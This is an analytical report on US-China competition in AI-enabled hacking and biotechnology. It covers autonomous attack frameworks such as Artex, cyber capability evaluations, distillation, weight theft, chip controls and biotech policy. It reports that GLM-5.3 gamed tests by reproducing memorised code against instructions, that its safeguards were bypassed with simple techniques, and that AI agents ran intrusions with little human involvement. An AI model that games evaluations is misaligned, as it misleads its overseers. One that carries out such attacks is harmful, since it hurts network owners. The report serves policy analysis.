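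In September 2026, Google reported that state-linked groups were still at an experimental stage, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). One Chinese espionage group used Gemini to design an automated attack framework but got no further than trying to build it. Another used several American models to write attack code and deceptive emails and to fix errors. Google had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous system against real targets. Anthropic's account of the GTG-1002 campaign is consistent with this only because people approved the campaign's main steps.

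Google changed its assessment two months later. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that Google's investigators found a system that turned newly published security updates into attacks and launched them without a person involved. Its operator probably wasn't Chinese. Comments in one file were in Russian, and the operator seemed interested in French websites.

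### Artex

Artex is a free program for penetration testing, in which security staff look for weaknesses in a network by attacking it with the owner's permission. Someone using the name Autumn-27 published it on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. The operator gives it a target and an objective. According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*, it then divides the job among several AI agents, which use existing security tools and decide what to do next based on the results.

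Artex has no AI model of its own, so the operator has to connect one. The FBI examined copies that attackers controlled and found that DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common choice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. These models were capable and cheap, and the FBI saw no safeguards against this use, so hackers don't need the best American models.

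The creator took Artex off GitHub on 8 October after reports of attacks and denied involvement, but many copies already existed. Playtech's *Hackerii chinezi și nord-coreeni folosesc inteligența artificială pentru a sparge sisteme informatice* cites a count of more than 130 variants. Shivam reports that the security company Check Point found 2,557 systems that had hosted Artex, 1,608 of them open to the public internet. In November a Chinese security company, ThreatBook, claimed ownership of Artex and began selling a paid version, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). Microsoft doesn't link ThreatBook to the attacks.

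Microsoft has seen several Chinese groups use Artex, including Salt Typhoon, which is best known for breaking into American telecommunications companies. It has also seen North Korean groups and ordinary criminals use the tool. South Korean police arrested seven people suspected of stealing about 8.2 million records from more than 90 organisations, mostly with Artex, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. Investigators who find Artex in a network therefore learn very little about who put it there.

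The largest Chinese case with published numbers began at ConnectWise, an American company that sells software to firms managing other companies' computers. Microsoft attributes the October attack to a China-aligned group it calls Storm-0940. The group used Artex to try to reach more than 2,250 customers' Microsoft 365 systems, and the security company Huntress identified at least 162 that the group had compromised. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the attack "enabled access" to all 2,250, a figure that counts attempts but could easily be read as the number of breaches.

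### The breaches of American agencies

On 4 December 2026 The New York Times reported that American officials believed China-linked hackers were probably behind a series of recent breaches of US government systems and had used Artex. The victims included the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture, according to LB.ua's *NYT* (2026). TRT Haber's *Çin bağlantılı hackerların, yapay zeka kullanarak bazı ABD kurumlarına sızmış olabileceği iddiası* identifies the FBI system as the National Crime Information Center, a database that police across the country use. Nobody has said publicly how much data the hackers took.

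LB.ua reports that investigators saw signs of Chinese involvement in the hackers' working hours and the kinds of network they targeted. Both are weak evidence. China shares its time zone with Taiwan, Singapore and the Philippines, and working hours are less informative when hackers use AI agents that can run all night. Many governments and criminals would also like to get into the FBI's systems. Officials may have better evidence that they haven't released.

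Three days before the New York Times story, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect federal civilian networks, had confirmed part of it. In *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), CISA acknowledged "numerous incidents" involving Artex and similar tools, including some at federal agencies, but named no country. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, reports that CISA wouldn't say how many agencies were affected. He also lists recent breaches at the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, among others, but doesn't establish which of them involved AI.

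By 5 December no American agency had publicly blamed China. CISA and the FBI declined to comment on the story, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. The Chinese embassy said that China opposes hacking and accused others of using cybersecurity to smear it. Trump came closest to confirming the report. Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex* quotes him as saying "We spy on China, they spy on us" and reports that he thought the Americans were better at it. He acknowledged spying in general, but his remark doesn't establish who broke into any particular agency.

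The officials are quite likely right about at least some of the breaches, though the available evidence doesn't show which ones. The main support for their claim is that Microsoft separately saw Chinese state groups using Artex in the same weeks.

### What Chinese hackers did without AI agents

Chinese hackers were already very successful before they had AI agents. The White House confirmed in December 2024 that Salt Typhoon had compromised at least eight American telecommunications companies. The group stole call records and got into the systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps, according to Help Net Security. In August 2025, agencies from 13 countries issued a joint warning about the group, which had targeted more than 600 organisations in 80 countries, according to Ankura (2025). The group broke in mainly through known flaws in network equipment.

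The attribution of Salt Typhoon is stronger than that of GTG-1002. The agencies connected Salt Typhoon to three named Chinese companies that supply the country's intelligence services, and they described flaws and tools that other investigators could look for. The 13 governments behind the attribution share intelligence, so their judgments aren't independent, but together they are still better evidence than one company's private logs.

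American agencies said in February 2024 that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that Microsoft had exposed in May 2023, had hidden in the networks of communications, energy, transport and water operators, in some cases for at least five years, so that China could disrupt them in a crisis. The group avoided detection partly by using administrative software already on its victims' computers.

Artex would be a poor tool for that kind of work, because its bursts of traffic are easy to notice in a network's logs. Google and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) have concluded that such tools give up stealth for speed. AI has therefore helped more with quick theft than with staying hidden for years. The NCSC warns that this may change when someone builds a framework designed for stealth.

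### China's accusations against the United States

In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security said it had solid evidence that the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American electronic spying agency, had broken into the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's official time. Telecommunications, finance and electricity networks depend on accurate time, so interfering with it could cause widespread disruption. A foreign ministry spokesman accused the US of preparing for large-scale destructive attacks, according to *China rejects US cyber smear* in the state newspaper Global Times. The US has made a very similar accusation about Volt Typhoon.

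The spokesman was responding to an August 2026 announcement by the Justice Department and the FBI that they had seized internet domains they said Chinese state hackers had used against American infrastructure. He objected that the claim "lacks evidence". China's own claims often lack evidence too. Global Times, citing an unnamed expert, also describes a group called NightEagle that it says has spied on Chinese AI, chip and defence organisations, in one case stealing emails for nearly a year. In April 2025 Chinese security officials accused three American "secret agents" of cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games in Harbin, according to AFP's *China slams CIA recruitment ads as 'naked political provocation'* (2025).

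These accusations deserve consideration even though they come from Beijing. Documents that Edward Snowden took from the NSA showed that the agency had broken into Huawei's servers, and an American president has boasted that the United States spies better than China, suggesting that it spies on China too. The specific claim about the time centre remains unverified because the ministry making it holds the best evidence.

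There is no public case of an American agency using AI agents to hack China, but that is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Most of what is known about Chinese use comes from American companies monitoring their own customers and networks, and those companies would be unlikely to expose an operation by their own government.

### Speed, scale, cost and success rate

AI has made intrusions faster. In one campaign, Storm-0940 went from choosing targets to holding privileged access in under three hours. In another case, an agent went from searching public code for secrets to taking data in five minutes. Defenders can't easily keep up. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems points out in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that an alert can arrive in seconds, but the decision to shut down an important system can still take an hour.

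The evidence on scale is almost as good. CISA finds that the new tools let hackers attack more organisations and try more ways into each one. Companies that help victims of hacking reported 30% to 100% more breaches in November 2026 than a year earlier, according to Greig. AI may not explain all of the increase. Google found that newly disclosed software flaws and attacks on them nearly doubled between January and August, which would have given hackers more flaws to exploit even without AI.

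Attacks have probably become cheaper, but nobody has published the full cost of a campaign. Roth argues that skilled hackers used to be scarce and so concentrated on valuable targets, whereas attackers can now use agents to examine even a small organisation's forgotten website. Using agents saves labour but adds computing costs. Google said in its September report that the price of advanced models and computing was one of the main barriers for attackers. Some criminals now steal access to AI services instead of paying for it, and a few of their victims have been billed more than $100,000 in a single day.

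There is no good evidence that AI has raised the success rate. The table below includes Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group that the security company CrowdStrike tracks. The figures for its attacks come from iAfrica.

| Operation | Targets | Known successes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, with Claude Code | About 30 | Up to 4 | Up to 13% |
| Storm-0940, with Artex, through ConnectWise | Over 2,250 | At least 162 | About 7% |
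| Vapor Panda, with Artex | Over 200 | At least 9 | About 4% |
| Unit 42's hacker, working by hand | Over 460 | 3 | Under 1% |
| Unit 42's hacker, with a DeepSeek agent | No total published | 0 | 0% |

These shares can't be compared, because some targets were much better defended than others and investigators may have missed successes. There is also no equivalent figure for similar hackers working without AI. CISA and Microsoft both find that Artex uses existing techniques, so there is little reason to expect it to succeed more often against any one target, but a hacker who can try 2,250 networks can still breach some of them with a low success rate.

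A case involving Cairn, a tool similar to Artex, may be an exception. Amazon reported in November 2026 that Chinese hackers had apparently used Cairn to discover a previously unknown flaw while breaking into several Asian universities, according to Greig. Security updates don't protect against a flaw that the software's maker hasn't found. If agents begin to find such flaws regularly, they could raise the success rate of intrusion attempts as well as their number.

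## Holding a lead in cyber-capable models

DeepSeek's models were mostly enough for the hackers who used Artex. But the best American models can carry out attacks in a simulated network where cheaper models still fail, and the American developers restrict who may use them for hacking. These restrictions give defenders a head start until someone publishes a similarly capable model.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

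Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic's post *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) calls Mythos Preview the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make it do something its owner doesn't want, such as run an intruder's commands.

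The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tested Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attacker must complete 32 steps in order, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version did so in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of the institute's simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, so the advance wasn't confined to one company.

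The simulation is easier than most real attacks. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. The designers also made sure there was a route through the network. A model that completes the simulation can probably take over a small, badly defended network once somebody gets it inside. Many businesses have networks like that, but a large bank shouldn't.

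Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing instead of putting it on general sale. Fasano and colleagues write that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That number measures how much repair work there is to do, since a flaw remains dangerous until the software's maker fixes it and users install the fix.

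OpenAI took a similar approach to GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI limits the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Both companies require organisations to register before using the models best at writing exploits, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

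Several Chinese security companies, including 360 Security Technology in June 2026, responded by claiming to have built models equivalent to Mythos, according to Infosecurity Magazine. They sell security products, so they had a commercial reason to make the claim. The Chinese lab Z.ai offered better evidence. On 14 August it said its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. It then published the weights. Two weeks is far too short to repair widely used software, and Z.ai can't take the weights back.

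### How far behind the Chinese models are

A capability lag is the time by which one group of models trails another on the same measure. UK AISI published its first estimate of this lag for hacking in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It scored two Chinese open-weight models, looked for earlier closed models with similar scores, and counted the months between the release dates. It took one set of scores from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a code, with five attempts at each, and another from ten runs of The Last Ones.

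| Chinese model | Test | Closest American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

UK AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. This slightly understates DeepSeek's lag, because on the simulated network V4-Pro did worse than a model that was seven months older and wasn't among the best at hacking even when it was new.

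UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has few such simulations and because a model can get stuck through poor planning as well as poor hacking. The short tasks also provide little evidence about attacks on well-defended targets, since only eight of the 70 were at expert level. The institute made no special effort to maximize the Chinese models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated their abilities.

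Newer Chinese models have made the American lead less clear. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and the British and American testing centres, UK AISI and CAISI, examined it together (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in 1 of 10 attempts, only three months after UK AISI's results for Mythos Preview.

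Kimi K3 did much worse at writing exploits. The testers gave it 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. It never achieved an attacker's best result, which is to run any code they like on the victim's machine. The strongest American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. These results point to a much longer lag than the three months that the first completed network attack alone would suggest.

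GLM-5.3 narrowed that gap. Anthropic found that the model produced working exploits in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The American government estimated that GLM-5.3 trailed the leading American models by about four months.

In late October the security research company Irregular published its own tests of GLM-5.3. The model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Astra had completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment, though the tests weren't identical. Irregular's results are compatible with Anthropic's. GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with an American model from April, but by then OpenAI had released a stronger one. Finishing a long attack also takes more than writing a good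 exploit. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* had found that the previous version did best on short technical tasks.

GLM-5.3 also cheated in a different set of Irregular's tests by repeatedly reproducing computer code from memory after the testers had told it not to. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) distinguishes this behaviour from the model's results in the simulated attacks. A test that checks only the final answer will overrate a model that cheats in this way. An attacker could still use code recalled from memory, but it is much less useful against a flaw that nobody has published.

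All these comparisons leave out models that companies keep private. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), the National Security Agency warned on 2 December 2026 that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies were a significant threat to encryption, although American officials described the risk as neither immediate nor widespread. The American lead may therefore be larger than public tests suggest.

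The American lead matters less to criminals than which models they can download. People outside Glasswing had little chance of using Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3 may have been the first similarly skilled model they could use freely. Using simple techniques, Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, but Irregular also found that the model refused none of the offensive tasks it was given.

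### What four to seven months are worth

In February 2026 UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model can do, measured by how long a human expert would take, was doubling every 4.7 months. A lag of *L* months then corresponds to a factor of 2^(*L*/4.7):

- for 4 months, 2^(4/4.7) ≈ 1.8
- for 7 months, 2^(7/4.7) ≈ 2.8

If the best American model could do a task that takes an expert ten hours, a model with this lag could do one that takes an expert 3.6 to 5.5 hours. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. UK AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the doubling time at roughly eight months, which would give factors of only 1.4 and 1.8.

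The true difference in skill could also be larger than in the example. If progress has sped up, the same lag in months now means a bigger difference. UK AISI counts the advances made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the biggest it has seen since it began testing in 2023, and cautions that its July estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match them.

Defenders can do a lot in four to seven months, mostly without AI. They can install security updates, replace equipment that no longer gets them, take forgotten servers offline, and divide their networks so that one stolen password doesn't give access to everything. Those with access to a restricted model can search their own software for flaws before attackers can. But a hospital may have scanners that only the manufacturer can update, and a factory may have to wait months before it can stop its machines to update them.

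The preparation also has to continue, because the most capable models keep improving. If open-weight models stay as far behind as they are now, one as good as Astra will appear between January and April 2027.

It will probably be cheap to use as well. UK AISI estimates that a full-length run of The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one run with Claude. That would help someone who wanted to try 70 different networks, but it wouldn't help much against a single network if the model always got stuck at the same step.

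### Distillation

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model a very large number of questions and tasks, records the answers and discards the bad ones. It then trains its own model to predict the remaining answers word by word, much as models learn from ordinary text. Answers that include the steps taken to reach them are the most valuable. If an agent's record includes every command it used to find a fault, the weaker model can learn the method as well as the result. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about Chinese companies distilling American models without permission.

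In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of sending Claude millions of queries through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic, which doesn't allow the use of Claude in China, said this broke its terms of service and regional restrictions. As with the GTG-1002 campaign, outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for who was behind the accounts.

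The American government has since made the same accusation. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI said in September that Chinese AI companies were distilling American frontier models. In November, a joint congressional report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities taken from American models. Beijing rejects the accusations and calls American policy "hegemonism", according to Business Today's *Chinese defence AI reportedly trained using OpenAI, Anthropic outputs*. Beijing has also threatened countermeasures if Washington tries to constrain Chinese models.

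Closing fraudulent accounts can't stop distillation completely, because Chinese developers can also buy records of other people's conversations with American models. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes this route as much harder to block. The House committee complains that American firms are helping to supply such data.

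Military researchers use the technique too. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, reviewed more than 60 papers in which, he says, scientists linked to the Chinese military tried to transfer the reasoning of Western models to smaller ones they could run themselves. Possible uses include drones and cyber operations. The papers are good evidence of interest, but they don't show that the Chinese military has a working system.

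The hardest thing to establish is how much distillation improves a model. The numbers of accounts and queries measure the laboratories' effort, not the improvement in their models. Measuring the improvement would require training the same model twice, once with the American models' answers and once without. Comparing finished models is a poor substitute. The software company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of two American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), and Z.ai didn't respond to a request for comment. But models can also resemble one another because they learn from internet text that includes many chatbots' answers.

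Distillation may work less well for advanced hacking than for ordinary programming, because American companies' public models refuse many requests for exploits and a copier can therefore collect relatively few good examples. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly on the hardest exploits.

GLM-5.3 is harder to explain as a copy of an American model. It came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits, but only selected defenders could use Mythos Preview, so Z.ai could hardly have sent it millions of queries. A laboratory can also train a model to write exploits by trial and error, because a computer can check automatically whether an attack worked. This takes computing power but does not require an American model. Distillation has probably helped Chinese companies build good general models more quickly,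 and they then seem able to add much of the hacking skill themselves. Better protection against distillation would slow them down, but it is unknown by how much.

### Theft of model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets all of its abilities at once, without the filters its developer uses to block dangerous requests. Running the model still takes powerful chips, but far fewer than training it did.

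RAND (2024) proposed five security levels for protecting model weights, each meant to stop a more capable kind of attacker. The lowest is meant to stop amateurs. The highest is meant to stop the most capable states and includes measures that weren't yet feasible. RAND estimated that an attack through flaws in the software that runs a model would have less than a 20% chance of success for an amateur and more than 80% for the most capable states.

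On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three on RAND's security scale. The press accounts don't identify who made the assessments. The paper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters couldn't verify the story, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

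A rating of three would be inadequate even if both companies fully met it, because that level isn't designed to stop a state like China. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 security measures for it, aimed at organised criminals and disloyal employees, and estimates that a company would need six to twelve months to implement them. That is about as long as the lead the measures would protect.

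The report is credible because Anthropic had already admitted much the same thing. In August it acknowledged that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state hackers using advanced techniques, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Anthropic added that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. OpenAI told ProtoThema's source that model security was one of its main priorities and that it had several layers of protection.

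Better security would slow the companies down. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both, says they would have to cut systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and limit what employees can see. The Israeli news site Ynet reports that Anthropic has delayed its next training run by at least six weeks and moved dozens of staff to security work. Six weeks is about a fifth to a third of a lead of four to seven months, but Anthropic could lose the whole lead if its weights were stolen.

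Ynet notes that the Financial Times story contains no evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models. An older report of theft comes from Edouard and Jeremie Harris, whose firm Gladstone AI advises the American government. They said in 2025 that they had learned of an attack on a large American company's AI data centre in which the intruders took intellectual property. TIME's *Exclusive Report* doesn't identify the company, the intruders or exactly what they took. A successful thief would have good reason to keep quiet, so the lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring.

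Open-weight models improve so quickly that theft is less valuable than it seems. A stolen copy of Astra would be better than anything a Chinese agency could download for perhaps half a year, after which the agency would have to steal again. But half a year of exclusive access to the best hacking model could be very useful to a spy agency, which could use it to enter networks and stay there long after the model was out of date.

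### Chip controls

Chip controls limit how much computing power Chinese companies have to train their next model and how many copies of it they can run, but they don't protect any particular model. The United States loosened its controls in January 2026 with a rule that lets the Commerce Department approve H200 sales to China case by case, where it had previously presumed it would refuse them. It tightened the controls in November with limits on remote access.

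The H200 rule could increase China's computing power by about half. IFP thinks a million sales are possible, and an H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A million H200s would also add more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggled chips. Chinese companies may buy fewer, though, because Beijing wants them to use Chinese chips.

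80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says the US has about 16 times as much computing power as China, and that China's best models lag by six and a half months across dozens of general tests. It argues that China couldn't keep up without American help, including chips. Supporters of export controls can therefore say that China would have caught up without the controls, and that closing the gaps in them would widen the American lead.

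Sceptics of the chip controls can point out that the United States has 16 times the computing power but leads by only about half a year, and that China's lag in hacking shrank while the controls were in force. These facts don't settle whether the controls work, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would have been with unlimited chips. Smuggling, rented chips, distillation and better training methods could each explain some of the catching up. The controls have also encouraged China to invest in its own chips, which could eventually make the controls useless.

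The controls probably slow the training of new Chinese models, since companies short of chips can run fewer experiments. They do much less to stop people hacking with models that already exist. A full-length attempt at The Last Ones costs less than $50 with GLM-5.2, and even a spy agency running thousands of agents would need far fewer chips than a company training a frontier model. Tighter controls today would mainly affect models released in 2027 and later.

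Washington also has no agreed idea of how large a lead it needs. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes meeting people there who wanted stricter chip controls and more protection against distillation so that the United States could slow its own AI development. When Qian asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. For hacking, at least, a reasonable test is whether the lead lasts longer than defenders need to fix the vulnerabilities the best model can find. A large cloud company might fix them within weeks, but a hospital with old equipment could need years, which is longer than any lead the United States has recently held.

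## Synthetic biology: the US commission's warning and the tests of AI's contribution

AI can carry out much of a cyber intrusion because every step happens on a computer. Synthetic biology also requires people to grow cells, measure out liquids and keep samples clean, so a better model takes over less of the work. American officials worry that China will come to dominate the biotechnology industry and, separately, that AI will help someone make a biological weapon.

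### How AI enters the design cycle

Synthetic biologists work in a cycle of designing, building and testing. Suppose a team wants a yeast that produces an ingredient for a medicine. It designs a genetic sequence that should give the yeast this ability and orders the DNA from a company that makes it. The team puts the DNA into yeast cells, grows them and measures how much of the ingredient they produce. It then uses the results to improve the design.

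AI has changed the design stage most. Genes contain instructions for making proteins, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. AlphaFold, a model from Google DeepMind, predicts that shape from the protein's sequence. Biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data, propose new proteins or genetic sequences for a chosen purpose. A team can therefore reject many poor designs before paying for any DNA. General chatbots help plan experiments and work out why one failed. In some laboratories, software directs robots that do the routine handling.

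The physical stages are still slow. Insilico Medicine, which does research in Hong Kong, announced in 2023 that it had produced the first drug generated entirely by AI, a treatment for a deadly lung disease. Two years later the drug was still in mid-stage trials, because patients must take a drug for months before doctors can tell whether it works.

### The commission's warning

In 2022 Congress asked the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), chaired by the Republican senator Todd Young, how to keep the United States ahead. NSCEB's *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025) concludes that China is "quickly ascending to biotechnology dominance" and that the United States has three years to respond, after which it might never catch up. A little over a year earlier, the commissioners had believed that the United States was still ahead.

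The commission wants the government to spend at least $15 billion over five years, mainly to attract private investment. It also wants a coordination office in the White House, an investment fund, shared factories where companies can try out large-scale production, and better biological data for training AI. It calls the programme a "two-track strategy" to speed up American innovation and slow China down.

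The commission's best evidence concerns drug supply. It reports that 79% of American biopharmaceutical companies in a 2024 survey depended on Chinese companies for some of their manufacturing. The largest supplier, WuXi AppTec, makes ingredients for drugs against leukaemia, HIV and obesity. The commission also imagines China withholding a cancer drug during a crisis over Taiwan. It acknowledges that this scenario is fictional, but China did cut off American supplies of two metals used in semiconductors in late 2024.

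Other indicators are weaker. The commissioners cite a 400-fold increase in China's biopharmaceutical research spending over a decade, but growth that fast requires a very low starting point, and they don't compare the resulting level with American spending. They also write that the United States has more biotechnology patents and companies than any other country, and capital markets four times the size of China's.

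The deadline is the least convincing part of the commission's warning. The commissioners never define what losing would look like, so nobody will be able to check in April 2028 whether the United States has lost. Their claim that a loss could be permanent also conflicts with their own later evidence. NSCEB's *The Future of U.S.–China Biotechnology Competition* (December 2025) describes China's drug industry as rising "from near irrelevance to dominance" in three years. If China could catch up that quickly, the United States presumably could too.

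### China's bioeconomy plans

China's main planning agency published the country's first national bioeconomy plan in May 2022. It covers medicine, farming, biological substitutes for oil-based products, and biosecurity. The national five-year plan of March 2026 continues this policy. According to NSCEB's *U.S. vs. China*, the 2026 plan names biomedicine, biomanufacturing and brain-computer interfaces among its priorities and calls for national data resources to train AI in fields including health.

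In 2023 the Chinese government listed 32 molecules that it wanted the country's companies to produce biologically, including ingredients for drugs, packaging and solvents. In 2025 it announced partnerships with 43 companies to build pilot plants. The United States has put $400 million into a similar network, but none of its three announced facilities was operating when NSCEB made the comparison.

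China's state guidance funds are harder to assess. At their peak in 2021, about 1,800 funds had a combined fundraising target of more than $1.5 trillion. That target covered all strategic industries, so it doesn't show how much money reached biotechnology. NSCEB concedes that many of the funds fail because of cautious partners or misuse of the money. China also has a serious weakness in data. NSCEB cites an estimate that up to 80% of Chinese life-science research depends on American datasets, to which Washington has restricted access.

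Changes to drug regulation have probably helped China more than any of these measures. Since 2018, companies have been able to start a clinical trial if the regulator raises no objection within a set period. Approval often used to take more than a year. Since 2019, they have also been able to hold a drug's licence without owning a factory, which lets small firms concentrate on research. China approved 66 innovative drugs in 2023, up from 20 in 2019.

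The United States could copy much of this without restricting anyone. In June 2026 its drug regulator, the FDA, announced Operation TrialBlazer, a plan to keep early trials in the country, partly by authorizing them faster, according to National Law Review's *2 Tracks, 1 Enterprise Strategy*.

### How the two industries compare

Western companies now pay for the right to develop or sell drugs from Chinese companies, which used to copy Western drugs. Li (2026), in *Record Chinese biotech out-licensing meets rising US scrutiny*, reported a record level of these licensing deals in July 2026. Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026) gives a total for 2025 and more detail on the manufacturing survey.

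| Measure | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Drug trials listed in 2024 (NSCEB) | China over 7,100, United States about 6,000 | A small trial counts as much as a large one |
| Chinese share of licensing deals with at least $50 million upfront (NSCEB) | 5% in 2022, 42% in early 2025 | Compares a whole year with one quarter |
| Value of licences for Chinese drugs in 2025 (Legal 500) | About $136 billion | Such totals usually include payments due only if a drug succeeds |
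| American companies using a Chinese manufacturer (Legal 500) | 79% of 124 surveyed | One contract is enough to count |

Independent comparisons broadly support the commission's warning but are less alarming. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute found in 2024 that China produced more than half of the most-cited research in synthetic biology, while the United States still led in genetic engineering and vaccines. Harvard's Belfer Center ranked the United States ahead in biotechnology overall in 2025 but judged that China was better placed to overtake it there than in any other field.

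China has probably taken the lead in early drug trials and low-cost contract manufacturing, and it now produces a large share of new drug candidates. But it doesn't dominate the industry, because American companies buy many of the drugs and American patients pay for much of the industry's profit. The two countries also depend on each other. American biotechnology companies estimate they would need at least eight years to replace WuXi AppTec, and about 65% of WuXi AppTec's revenue in 2023 came from American customers. If the Chinese government cut off the supply, it would badly damage one of China's most successful companies. It might still cut off the supply in a war, which is a good reason for the United States to have other suppliers of essential medicines.

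BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* (2025) points out that the commission finished its report before the Trump administration froze billions of dollars of university research money and pushed out a quarter of the FDA's staff. Even FDD (2026), a Washington research group that takes a hard line on China, told a government trade inquiry that federal science funding had not kept pace with the field. If losing the lead would be as dangerous as the commission says, cutting research is hard to justify.

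### What Washington has enacted

By 1 August 2026, 26 provisions that at least partly reflect the commission's recommendations had become law, according to NSCEB (2026). Several of the most important ideas were still bills, including, as of the spring, the national strategy and the investment fund. In September, members of Congress introduced two bills to protect biotechnology as critical infrastructure, as Legal 500's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology And Biomanufacturing As Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports.

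The best-known law is the BIOSECURE Act, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence act. According to Baker McKenzie's *United States* (2026), it will stop federal agencies from buying equipment or services from "biotechnology companies of concern", and from hiring contractors who use them for federal work. Earlier drafts named five Chinese companies, but according to Sidley's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), the final version leaves the choice to officials. The White House budget office must publish the first list of companies by 18 December 2026.

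The bans will probably begin in the second half of 2028, and some existing contracts can continue until about 2033. The commission's three-year window will have closed before the bans begin, but the delay is still sensible because a sudden break would interrupt drug trials and supplies.

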